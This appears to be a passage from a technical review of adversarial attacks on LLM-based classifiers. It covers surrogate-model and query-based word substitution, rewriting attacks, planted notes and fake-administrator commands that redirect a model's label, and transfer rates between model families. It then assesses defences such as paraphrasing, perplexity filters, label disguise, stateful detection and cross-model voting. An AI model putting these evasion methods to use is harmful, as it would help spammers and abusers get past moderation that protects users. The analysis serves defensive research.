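| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 20.4% | 72.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 15.6% | 64.4% | 16.3% |

Liu and colleagues count only texts that the target first classified correctly, and neither task has near-synonymous labels like those in Emotion. Yelp's only labels are positive and negative. These results are therefore the best evidence that small surrogates can cause real errors in prompted classifiers, although all three targets are old. On AG News, the rates for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are slightly above the 30.7% and 38.3% that Formento and colleagues reached by asking the models to state their confidence.

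The Yelp figures are probably too high, because 15% of an average Yelp review is about 20 words and the attack sets no minimum similarity. In Liu and colleagues' examples of attacks on BERT, "great" soup becomes "whopping" soup and "good" performances become "adequate" ones. A reader might well find the second review less positive after the change. The paper reports no check by human readers.

The varied weights and final ranking that give SEP-Attack its name contribute little. In tests on BERT, replacing the varied weights with random ones lowered success on AG News from 58.8% to 57.3%. Skipping the ranking lowered it to 58.4%, a difference of about two texts out of 500. The ranking may be weak because it uses very few neighbours, one for a 20-word text and three for a 150-word one. On Yelp, the paper's ablation gives 99.1% for the full attack, but its main results give 93.0%, and 99.1%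 is the figure for IMDB. If 93.0% is correct, the varied weights add about three points on Yelp. Most of SEP-Attack's advantage over earlier ensemble attacks must then come from repeatedly replacing and restoring words, or from having better candidates for its ten tries.

### Surrogates for numbers written as text

A surrogate for a language model can be a different kind of model. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked seven large language models used to detect malicious network traffic. Each model reads a written list of measurements, such as the number of packets sent. The surrogate is XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees and works directly on the numbers. The attacker trains it on public data, changes only measurements that a sender controls, and never queries the target.

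Li also ran the altered records on conventional classifiers, a comparison the text studies lack. On one dataset of traffic from connected household devices, the attack succeeded 7.2 times as often on the language models as on LightGBM, another tree-based classifier. On a second dataset the ratio was 1.4, on two others the results were similar, and on the fifth the attack succeeded more often on LightGBM. Language models are therefore not always more fragile than the classifiers they might replace, even when the surrogate is similar in type to the conventional classifier.

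Replacing XGBoost with a small neural network or a linear model gave similar success rates against the language models. TDOA's encoder and clustering method also hardly matter, which suggests that an attacker can use any reasonable surrogate. Li's altered records are less realistic than altered text in that they can contain a fractional number of packets, and Li did not check that the altered traffic would still do harm.

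The method of searching the surrogate mattered more. Li compared a greedy search, which changes one measurement at a time, with two methods that adjust all the permitted measurements together. The greedy changes transferred less well in all 27 combinations of language model and dataset. TDOA and SEP-Attack also search greedily, changing one word at a time, but text allows fewer alternatives because an attacker can't change every word in a message by a tiny amount.

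## Whether adversarial text transfers between GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other families

A spammer who can't query a filter, or doesn't know which model it uses, has to build the message on another model and hope that it transfers. That other model can be a small surrogate or a large model that the spammer reaches through an ordinary account. For example, the spammer might develop a message on GPT and send it to a filter that uses Claude or DeepSeek.

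### The transfer rate

Call the source model A and the new model B. The transfer rate counts only texts that fool A and that B classified correctly before the change:

T(A→B) = (those texts that B now gets wrong) / (all those texts)

In a hypothetical test, model A catches 190 spam messages. An attack alters all of them, and 100 then get past A. Model B catches 90 of those 100 in their original form but misses 36 of the 90 after the attack, so the transfer rate is 36/90, or 40%. Of the 90 messages on which the attack failed against A, B catches 81 in their original form and misses 9 of those 81 after the attack.

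The same test can produce other percentages. If the researchers send B all 100 messages that fooled A and count every miss, including 8 messages that B had missed from the start, they get 44%. If they instead exclude the messages B had missed from the start but include those on which the attack failed against A, they get (36 + 9)/(90 + 81), or 26%. The cross-model results on Jev are of this last kind.

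A transfer rate also needs a control group, because B might have failed on almost any altered text. For each of the 90 messages, the researchers replace the same number of words with random synonyms from the same lists, without querying A. Suppose B misses 18 of these versions, or 20%. Using A to build the text then accounts for the other 20 points of the 40% transfer rate. With 90 messages per group, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 7 to 33 points. With 20 messages per group, it would include zero.

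The transfer rate from model B to model A can be very different from the rate from A to B. If A is much harder to fool than B, an edit that fools A will often fool B too, but an edit that barely fools B may have no effect on A.

### Attacks that still get feedback

In a pure transfer test, the attacker finishes the text before the target model classifies any version of it. Some results described as transfer don't meet this condition. Chen and colleagues call their attack PGEA transferable, but to test it on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 they reran the whole attack on each model. When Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o to attack Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o received Llama's label after every attempt. In *EvoHarmBench*, posts rewritten by DeepSeek got past GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek had each moderator's verdicts when it revised its strategy. Although these attacks show that a model from one family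 can write text that fools a model from another, they don't show that text which fools the first model also fools the second.

Other tests fix the texts in advance but try several per original and count a success if any works, which can raise the success rate a great deal. Hu and colleagues built altered requests on Jev and sent them unchanged to eight open decision models. Single requests flipped 34.0% to 51.7% of correct decisions, but at least one of the twelve attack methods worked on 78.9% to 95.8% of each model's questions. An attacker who can post several versions can also benefit from repeated tries, but the control group then needs the same number of tries.

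An attacker who uses a copy of the target to choose a text is also getting feedback. In a case study, Hu and colleagues got a request past a guardrail that prompts Jev with its own questions. They used text built for a different question, chosen by screening candidates on a re-implementation of the guardrail. Without this copy, an attacker would have had to guess which candidate to send.

### Results between named models

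*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also built adversarial texts against Jev and tested them on other typed decision models. The table combines its results with those of Hu and colleagues and of two tests on older models.

| Text built on | Tried unchanged on | Date | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (version not stated) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Small public classifiers | November 2025 | 68.5%–100% |
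| Llama-3-70B | Small public classifiers | November 2025 | 82.0%–100% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Open-Jev-9B | September 2026 | 45.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Kev-4B | September 2026 | 41.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decider-4B v2.1 | September 2026 | 51.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decider-2B v8 / v10 | September 2026 | 46.4% / 46.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | StartLux 4B-Instant / AutoThink | September 2026 | 39.4% / 42.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Von 1.3 | September 2026 | 42.1% |
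| Jev 1.13.0 | jevhome-ettin-1b | September 2026 | 51.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | jevhome-E | September 2026 | 34.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | CLM v0.1 | September 2026 | 34.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Kev-9B | October 2026 | 49.1% (20.0% after checks) |
| Jev 1.13.0 | AutoTrust JEV-27B | October 2026 | 48.8% (12.5%) |
| Jev 1.13.0 | OpenJEV | October 2026 | 45.4% (12.8%) |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Bosun 3.1 | October 2026 | 38.9% (22.5%) |
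| Jev 1.13.0 | Liquid D1 | October 2026 | 51.9% (19.5%) |

These percentages measure different things. Only the rows for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are limited to texts that fooled the source model. The Jev rows include texts that failed to fool Jev, and the October rows count a success if any of several texts worked. None of these studies tests whether text that fooled a GPT model also fools Claude or DeepSeek.

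Models with unrelated names in the table can also belong to the same family. Kev-9B builds on Qwen3.5 and AutoTrust's model on Qwen3.8, so their errors are not independent evidence of transfer between families.

### Claude as a surrogate for GPT

The only transfer result listed here between two of the best-known families comes from a side experiment. It appears in the September 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper on TDOA, the attack that trains a small surrogate on 50 labels. When they replaced the trained surrogate with Claude and attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, success fell by 22.95% on average. They also list Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as targets but report no results for attacks on either.

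The 23% drop with Claude seems to be in percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper. TDOA averaged 43.5% over its four tests with one candidate per text, so Claude would have reached about 20.5%, or 33.5% if the drop is relative. In the CEMA study, random letter deletion changed GPT-4o's label on 14% to 15% of texts from the same two datasets. If the drop is in percentage points, text built on Claude may have done only a little better than random deletion.

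That result is weak evidence about transfer from Claude to GPT. TDOA needs probabilities from its surrogate, but Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return any, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what they used instead. The search on Claude may have been poor because it lacked a graded signal, however similar the two models are. The trained surrogate had also learned from the target's own labels.

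They also don't report how many of the texts fooled Claude, so the ablation is compatible with different transfer rates. If every text fooled Claude, a success rate of 20.5% over all texts would mean a transfer rate of 20.5%. If only 40% did, and the rest never fooled GPT, the transfer rate would be 0.205/0.40, or about 51%.

A 12-layer surrogate produced better attacks on GPT-4o than Claude did, even though it has much less in common with GPT-4o. This suggests that an attacker's source model doesn't have to resemble the target closely. It may matter more that the attacker can read the source model's probabilities and test thousands of edits on it for free.

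### From large models to small classifiers

Sultana and colleagues took the texts that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B in their rewriting attack, Dynamic Deceptor, and tested them on public classifiers not used in the attack.

| Texts | Built on GPT-4o | Built on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| Second spam dataset | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 68.5% | 90.9% |
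| False political statements | 72.0% | 100% |

The targets are much smaller than GPT, Claude or DeepSeek. One is a BERT model trained on toxic comments, and another is a general-purpose classifier used for both spam and political statements. Transfer from a large model to a small one is easier than the reverse if the small one depends more on particular words. The results don't show whether a rewrite that fools GPT-4o would also fool Claude.

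The rates may also include errors that the small classifiers made before the messages were rewritten. The general-purpose classifier was right on 90.16% of unaltered spam messages, which matches 55 of the 61 SMS messages that Dynamic Deceptor got past Llama-3-70B. After the rewriting, it missed 50 of the 61. If those 50 include all six messages it had already missed, the transfer rate is 44/55, or 80%. If they include none of the six, it is 50/55, or 91%. The correction is small for spam, but Sultana and colleagues don't report the hate-speech classifier's accuracy on unaltered text, so its rate can't be corrected in the same way.

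More seriously, the test has no control group. A paraphrase of a spam message, written without any attempt to fool a model, might also get past a small classifier. The 100% rate on hate speech is especially hard to interpret, because some of those rewrites had lost their insults and may no longer have been hateful.

### Rewording, arguments and commands built on Jev

The table below breaks down Hu and colleagues' results by kind of edit. Each row gives the share of correct decisions that the edits flipped on Jev, then the lowest and highest shares among the eight main open models.

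| Edit | Jev | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 6.7%–12.7% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2%–10.4% |
| One sentence paraphrased | 8.0% | 5.3%–13.6% |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4% | 47.5%–87.1% |
| Someone's opinion added | 57.5% | 53.8%–90.8% |
| Flawed argument added | 77.2% | 55.0%–96.0% |
| Command to give another answer | 92.0% | 52.8%–89.7% |
| Notice from a fake administrator | 86.1% | 44.3%–87.8% |
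| Wrong options that are nearly right | 8.3% | 17.3%–83.9% |

Character edits lost roughly half or more of their effect on every open model. They also took the most searching, with a median of 578 queries per success on Jev, and much of what the search found was apparently specific to Jev. Arguments and commands took a median of 24 queries and worked on almost every model.

Although these are not transfer rates, they put limits on them. If a share a of the texts fools A and a share b fools B, the transfer rate must lie between

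max(0, a + b − 1) / a and min(a, b) / a.

Take Open-Jev-9B. The three kinds of added background, opinion and argument together flipped 67.5% of decisions on Jev and 77.0% on Open-Jev-9B. At least (0.675 + 0.770 − 1)/0.675, or 66%, of the texts that fooled Jev must also have fooled Open-Jev-9B. For the three kinds of rewording, the shares are 13.4% and 8.9%, and the transfer rate could be anything from 0% to 66%. (Both calculations are approximate, because each model's rate covers only the questions that it first answered correctly.)

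High overlap doesn't show that using Jev to build the text helped. Added background, opinions and arguments worked better on five of the open models than on Jev itself, so these models may simply be easy to persuade. On Jev, Hu and colleagues found that the attacking model's first version flipped 13.1% of decisions, while the full search flipped 43.2%. Testing those first versions on the open models would show how much of the search's benefit carries over.

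The last row of the table shows failure without transfer. Nearly right options fooled Jev 8.3% of the time and jevhome-E 83.9% of the time, so most of jevhome-E's errors must have come from requests that Jev handled correctly. Because jevhome-E compares embeddings, it has particular trouble with options that resemble the right answer.

Handwritten text that wasn't optimized against any model can also work across families. The note described earlier, which claimed that a news article's category was certain, made GPT-6 Luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash give every article the attacker's label. If a spammer has a sentence like that, it matters much less whether optimized text transfers.

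### What survives a check of the labels

In their main transfer test, Lan and colleagues only edited the text, mostly its characters, words and sentences. They made 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs on Jev, an average of 7.6 per input, and sent the same versions to five other models. If each version had a 6% chance of fooling a model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.94^7.6, or about 37%. The 38.9% for Bosun could therefore come from a much lower success rate per version. That rate is probably higher than 6%, since versions of the same input tend to succeed or fail together.

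Lan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each altered question to exclude edits that changed the correct answer. An altered question passed only if both models gave the reference answer. The success rates on the five models fell from 38.9–51.9% to 12.5–22.5% when only successes that passed this check were counted.

The check removed more on some tasks than on others. The next table gives results for questions with named options, first without the check and then with it.

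| Target | SMS spam | Film reviews (SST-2) | Passages that differ by a negation (NevIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (source) | 81.2% / 64.6% | 93.9% / 73.5% | 98.0% / 20.4% |
| Kev-9B | 23.7% / 18.4% | 70.2% / 34.0% | 80.5% / 7.3% |
| AutoTrust JEV-27B | 32.7% / 16.3% | 75.5% / 24.5% | 88.9% / 11.1% |
| OpenJEV | 22.4% / 10.2% | 64.6% / 16.7% | 90.2% / 11.8% |
| Bosun 3.1 | 56.1% / 43.9% | 68.1% / 31.9% | 69.2% / 23.1% |
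| Liquid D1 | 27.1% / 16.7% | 77.6% / 38.8% | 95.2% / 19.0% |

Transfer looked strongest on the negation task, but the check removed most of those successes, because a small edit can easily change which of two nearly opposite passages is the right one. Transfer was much weaker on spam, though a larger share of the successes passed the check.

However, the check discards a text as invalid if its true label is unchanged but GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash misclassifies it. The checked rates therefore leave out exactly the texts that transfer from Jev to those two families.

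The gap between the two rates gives indirect evidence about those texts. The percentages for SMS spam imply that Jev failed on 39 of 48 messages, and that 31 of those had a successful version that passed the check. For the other 8, every version that fooled Jev also got a wrong answer from GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or both. The same was true of 10 of the 46 film reviews on which Jev failed. If the true labels stayed the same and the two models had been right about the originals, the attacks transferred to GPT or DeepSeek on about a fifth of the inputs on which Jev failed. But some of the messages may have stopped being spam, and people would have to read them to find out.

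Hu and colleagues' review is less exposed to this problem. DeepSeek Flash judged whether the reference answer was still correct, and under their strictest criteria, Hu and colleagues removed a text only if GPT-6.1 agreed.

The best evidence that valid rewording can transfer comes from a smaller set of 141 texts. To select them, Lan and colleagues favoured texts that fooled more of their six models, had GPT-5 compare each with the original, and then had people decide every case. They tried the 141 texts on 30 models, 24 of which had played no part in the selection. The lowest error rate was 11.4%, for the small model GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M. But these texts are only 1.4% of those they started with, chosen for fooling several models at once. An attacker with access to several models could do the same selection before posting anything.

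### Three explanations for transfer

One explanation for transfer is that models learn similar features from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2017 how close different models' decision boundaries are. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, mainly from experiments on images, that models learn the same patterns, which help predict the label but which a small change can reverse. In text, an insulting word is plausibly such a pattern. In an example from Sultana and colleagues, Detoxify, a public classifier, gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence advising people not to call someone a certain insult. If GPT-4o depends on the same word, removing it will affect both models' judgments.

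Some texts may also be hard for every model to classify. Almost any edit could change the label a model gives a lukewarm review, so two models would often both fail on it even if they had learned quite different things.

Finally, the edit may have changed the true label. Two accurate models then agree on the new label, and the study counts their agreement as transfer.

SEP-Attack, which builds texts on four small surrogates, gives some support to the first explanation. Liu and colleagues used the same surrogates against several targets and allowed ten tries per Yelp review. The attack succeeded on 93.0% of reviews with a BERT model trained for the task. On the language models and two commercial sentiment services, it succeeded less often:

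| Target | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% |
| Google Cloud | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 64.1% |

Two of the surrogates, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are close relatives of BERT, so they should share more features with it than with GPT-3.5. But the other five targets come from five different developers, and their results are still within about 11 points of each other. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on the reviews or the edits than on how closely a target resembles the surrogates. Some of the edits probably changed the sentiment of the reviews.

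Text that Wang and colleagues built with VDBA worked about equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and somewhat better on Qwen2. They don't report whether the two GPT models failed on the same reviews.

One of Lan and colleagues' results counts against the first explanation. AutoTrust's developers trained the fast part of JEV-27B to imitate Jev 1.13, the version Lan and colleagues used to build their texts. If shared features were the main cause, JEV-27B should have been the easiest model to fool. Instead, it had the lowest checked rate of the five, 12.5%. However, it is much larger than Kev-9B and Bosun, which may have made it more robust and hidden some of the effect of shared features.

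### A test that would separate the explanations

Sultana and colleagues found substantial overlap between the texts that different attacks succeeded on, and concluded that some texts are inherently more vulnerable. This supports the second explanation, but some overlap is unavoidable when success rates are high. On hate speech, Dynamic Deceptor fooled GPT-4o on 96.8% of tweets and the simpler Static Deceptor on 92.0%, so the two must have shared at least 88.8% of the tweets. SMS spam is a better test because success rates were lower. Dynamic Deceptor got 51 of 99 messages past GPT-4o and Static Deceptor got 25. The two sets would share about 13 messages (51 × 25/99) if they were unrelated, and all 25 if the same messages were the easiest for both attacks.

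At least 26 messages (51 minus 25) have a Dynamic version that fooled GPT-4o and a Static version that didn't. Researchers could send both versions of each message to Claude and DeepSeek to study why text transfers between models, which overlap between attacks on one model can't show. Both versions come from the same original message, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between their results.

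Suppose a larger study has 60 such pairs, with edits of about the same size in both versions, and readers who don't know how any model answered label every text. If one explanation accounts for all the transfer, the results might look like this:

| Explanation | Claude's errors on versions that fooled GPT | Claude's errors on versions that failed on GPT | Readers' labels for the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
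| Shared features | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 | Mostly unchanged |
| Hard texts | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 | Mostly unchanged |
| Changed labels | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 | Mostly changed where Claude "erred" |

The first and third explanations predict the same model outputs, so only the readers can tell them apart. A language model would be a poor substitute for the readers, since it might rely on the same features that caused the error. Starting with messages that Claude labels correctly on, say, ten repeated calls would also exclude errors that would have happened even without an edit.

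Testing whether families matter requires several models per family. With two each from GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, researchers could build text on every model and try it on the other five, which gives six ordered pairs within families and 24 between them. If text transfers more often within families after adjusting for each target's robustness, that would point to features that related models share. Operators could also learn whether switching to another provider's model protects them better than updating to the next version. Hu and colleagues closely compared only one update, from Decider-2B v8 to v10, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The texts built on Jev flipped 45.7% of decisions on both versions.

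## Defences and how much they reduce the attacks

Switching to a different model can be a strong defence. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested language models that write compliance records from documents containing hidden instructions. The hidden instructions succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. That task isn't classification, though, and newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5 lost far more accuracy than GPT-4o when a sentence added to film reviews named the wrong label.

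An operator who keeps the same model can change the text before it is classified, change the instruction, limit what the attacker learns, or add other models and combine their labels by vote.

### Rewriting the text before classification

If an attack depends on exact wording, a paraphrase may undo it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the texts from TDOA-1, their surrogate attack that submits one version of each text. They also tried a reminder, a defence that puts warnings about adversarial text before and after the message. The table gives the attack's success rates.

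| Texts | Target model | No defence | Reminder | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| SST5 | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| SST5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

The reminder adds almost no overhead but removes only 8% to 17% of successful attacks. It is a general warning and doesn't identify which words the attacker changed. Paraphrasing removes 28% to 48% of successful attacks on Emotion but only 13% to 17% on SST5.

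One likely reason for the difference is that a faithful paraphrase preserves any change the edit made to the meaning. If the attacker has replaced "charming" with "quaint", the paraphraser has only "quaint" to work from and may write "old-fashioned". That can be enough to lower a review's rating by one grade on a five-grade scale.

Paraphrasing can also change the grade by itself, for example by turning "good" into "excellent". If it undid 28% of the successful attacks against GPT-4.1 on SST5, the same as its net effect on Emotion, the success rate would have fallen to 36.6%. The reported 44.3% would then mean that paraphrasing changed the label on about 16% of the texts where the attack had failed. Wang and colleagues don't report how often paraphrasing changes the label of an unaltered text, so readers can't check this estimate against their results.

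Their results on three small classifiers suggest that the use of grades as labels, rather than the film reviews themselves, limits how much paraphrasing helps. These classifiers label the same SST5 reviews with emotions instead of grades, and paraphrasing removed 26% to 36% of the attack's effect. The comparison is loose, because the models and the measure of success also differ.

Paraphrasing did worse against the Deceptor attacks, in which a language model rewrites the whole message. Sultana and colleagues paraphrased the rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o and classified them again. For Dynamic Deceptor, this corrected the labels of 22% of those rewrites for SMS spam and 25% for the second spam dataset, but only 10% for false political statements, 2% for hate speech and 1% for toxic comments. Of 99 SMS spam messages, the number that got through fell from 51 to 40.

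Sultana and colleagues attribute the poor results on abuse to the models' tendency to avoid writing it, which makes a paraphrase milder than its source. This could be a serious drawback, because the paraphraser might also soften an ordinary insult enough that the classifier misses it. Their test can't show how often this happens, since it covers only texts that had already fooled the classifier.

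*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* describes a defence designed for one attack. Rewrites that fooled the fact-checking systems were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims, harder to read, and full of words such as "reportedly" and "might". Bethany and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simplify each text before the fact-check.

| System | Attack success | After simplification | Relative reduction |
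|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.4% | 10.6% | 65% |
| Verifact | 40.3% | 20.8% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 58.3% | 40% |

The paper's headline figure of 65.18% is the relative reduction on the system that benefited most. The reduction was about half on the other two modern systems, which is still the best result described here for any defence against rewriting. But the simplifier is instructed to remove ambiguous qualifiers, and this can change whether a claim is true. For example, "the senator may have backed the bill" can be true when "the senator backed the bill" is false. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unattacked claims after simplification.

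Both defences add a model call. At the GPT-4o prices in the same paper ($5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), paraphrasing a 30-token message costs about 0.07 cents. Classifying it with a 200-token instruction costs about 0.12 cents, so paraphrasing raises the total cost by a little over half. The delay grows proportionally more, because the paraphraser writes the whole message while the classifier writes only a label.

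### Detecting altered text

An operator can also try to detect and block adversarial text. One kind of filter flags text with high perplexity, on the theory that a language model assigns tampered text a low probability. Sultana and colleagues tested such a filter, set to flag 1% of unaltered texts. It missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites in every test, and a version that checked five tokens at a time missed at least 97%.

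In Bethany and colleagues' study, the original claims had an average perplexity of 207, and the successful rewrites averaged 73 to 111. The lower perplexity isn't surprising, because a language model wrote the rewrites. A filter that blocks improbable wording would therefore block more of the originals than the rewrites.

Sultana and colleagues also asked the target model whether each text contained an attack. With one version of the question, this worked perfectly on embedded instructions. An earlier version, taken from previous research, also caught every attack but flagged 35% to 92% of the unaltered texts in four of the datasets.

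The same approach failed on rewrites. With GPT-4o, the detector flagged 4% of the toxic comments rewritten by Dynamic Deceptor and 26% of the unaltered ones. It was apparently reacting to hostility, which the rewriting had reduced. An operator who used it would mostly block people who hadn't tried to evade the classifier.

Combining filters helps less than their separate results suggest. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, planted instructions in work that language models had to grade or compare. They tested a perplexity filter, a list of suspicious phrases and a small trained classifier. Their strongest attack, which searches for effective wording, got past these filters 58%, 64% and 68% of the time, respectively. If each filter's misses were independent of the others', the attack would get past all three about 25% of the time. The actual figure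 was 42%, so the filters often missed the same texts.

### Changing the instruction and the labels

Placing the rules well can reduce attacks much more than adding a reminder. In Yao and colleagues' test on GPT-6 Luna, moving the rules into the system message almost entirely stopped a planted note from working. Warnings can also backfire, as one did in the suffix tests on Jev.

The Label Disguise Defense of Li and Shan hides the real label names from attackers. The operator gives the model a few example reviews, labelling favourable ones "green" and unfavourable ones "red". The model answers with one of these words, and the program translates it back to positive or negative. If an attacker plants a sentence telling the model to answer "negative", that word isn't among the possible answers.

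This defence should not stop synonym edits, because they don't mention the labels. If replacing "charming" with a synonym makes the model classify a favourable review as unfavourable, the model outputs "red" and the program translates it to "negative".

Li and Shan tested four pairs of aliases related to sentiment, such as good/bad and green/red, and four others, such as cat/dog. The table shows accuracy on attacked reviews for five of their nine models. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing would score 50%.

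| Model | No examples | Examples, real labels | Examples, sentiment aliases | Examples, other aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 49.4% | 58.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 67.5% | 64.3% | 72.7% | 50.8% |
| Mistral Large | 82.0% | 84.6% | 78.0% | 66.5% |

Examples with aliased labels should be compared with examples that use the real labels, because the examples may help on their own. Adding examples with the real labels raised accuracy on eight of the nine models, and by about 4.5 percentage points on average over all nine. Switching to sentiment aliases then raised accuracy on three models and lowered it on six, for an average loss of about half a point. The other aliases lowered accuracy on every model.

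The first version of the paper reported that the defence recovered part of the lost accuracy on every model. The revised version drops this conclusion and notes that nobody measured how the aliases affect accuracy on unattacked reviews, so the losses could come from a harder task, a stronger attack, or both.

An attacker can also describe the wrong answer in ordinary words. Yao and colleagues' notes did this and still worked on models that had to answer with a letter. The models' instructions listed the topic each letter stood for, so matching a description to a label was easier than with Li and Shan's aliases. Even so, the result shows that a mismatch in wording between the attack and the labels gives little protection.

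### Limiting the attacker's feedback

Feedback limits have had little direct testing on prompted classifiers, but the number of queries each attack needs gives a rough idea of what the limits would do. The table assumes the attacker can query only the operator's own filter.

| Attack | At most ten versions per message | Near-duplicate detection | No labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search (LBA, OASIS) | Stops most of it | Stops most of it | Stops it |
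| Rewriting with feedback | Little effect | Works only if it compares meaning | Removes the feedback |
| Surrogate trained on 50 labels, one version per text | No effect | Little effect | Stops the training |
| Surrogate trained without labels | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A ready-made note that names a label | No effect | Can catch reuse of the same note | No effect |

A very strict limit on tries per text would help considerably. TDOA's success rate is 23 to 30 percentage points lower with one version per text than with five, a larger drop than paraphrasing caused for TDOA-1 in any of the four tests. Limiting Bethany and colleagues' rewriting attack to four tries instead of ten would leave 60% to 75% of its successes, so it would still succeed on 24% to 30% of Verifact claims.

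A limit on each account only makes the spammer open more accounts, so the operator has to recognise when two posts are versions of the same message. Research on this began with images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for long runs of similar queries, which attacks produce but ordinary use of an image classifier rarely does. The system stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If the similarity is above a threshold, it can reject the query or ban the account, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes. *MalProtect* (2023), a version for malware detection, pools all users' queries so that an attacker can't avoid detection by switching accounts.

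Word searches should be easy to recognise, because two versions of a message usually share most of their words. Rewrites are harder to recognise. Those that fooled the three modern fact-checking systems differed by about 85 single-character edits from the original claims, which averaged only 103 characters. A comparison of embeddings could still match rewrites to each other, because they have to keep the original meaning, but it could also match many honest posts about the same news story. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) raises the same difficulty for language models in general, because ordinary users often send similar requests.

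Stateful detection can produce many false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports catching every attack sequence in one test, with a false-positive rate of 6%. If that rate applied to individual posts, a forum with a million honest posts a day would wrongly flag 60,000 of them.

Such a system has almost nothing to detect in a one-query attack. It could match the altered versions of TDOA's 50 training texts to their originals, but if the attacker has a thousand texts, the other 950 have no earlier version in the store to match.

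Delaying the labels also slows some attacks much more than others. With a delay of one hour, a word search that needs 50 replies in sequence takes more than two days, and one that needs 1,000 takes about six weeks. Eight rounds of rewriting take eight hours. TDOA can submit its 50 training texts together and have all the labels after one hour. Honest users would also wait an hour for every post.

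Withholding labels completely is difficult on a public forum, because a spammer can check from another account whether a post appeared. It also doesn't stop anyone from testing posts on the same model elsewhere.

### Voting across model families

An operator could ask GPT, Claude and DeepSeek and use the majority's label. How much this helps depends on transfer. Suppose a text fools the first model, and each of the others has a 40% chance of failing on it. The vote goes wrong if at least one of them does. If they fail independently, the probability is

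1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 64%.

With a transfer rate of 10%, it is 19%. If both models always fail on the same texts, the probabilities are 40% and 10%.

A spam filter can block a message if any of the three models labels it spam, instead of taking a majority vote. The attacker then has to fool all three, and the attack's success rate falls from 64% to 16%. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages, the combination flags up to 3%.

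The usual mathematical case for voting assumes independent errors. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability that a majority of k models gives the right answer is

P = Σ C(k, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)^(k−i), summed over every i greater than k/2,

where r is each model's chance of being right. With r = 0.6, three models reach 65% and nine reach 73%, and P approaches 1 as more models join.

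Real models share too many errors for this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine prompted models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

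n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, three models provide about 1.7 independent votes and cost roughly three times as much as one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Mixing families hardly helped, because the correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and 0.44 between models from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

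Some of this agreement may reflect disputed labels, but the pattern isn't limited to one task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The problem may also get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

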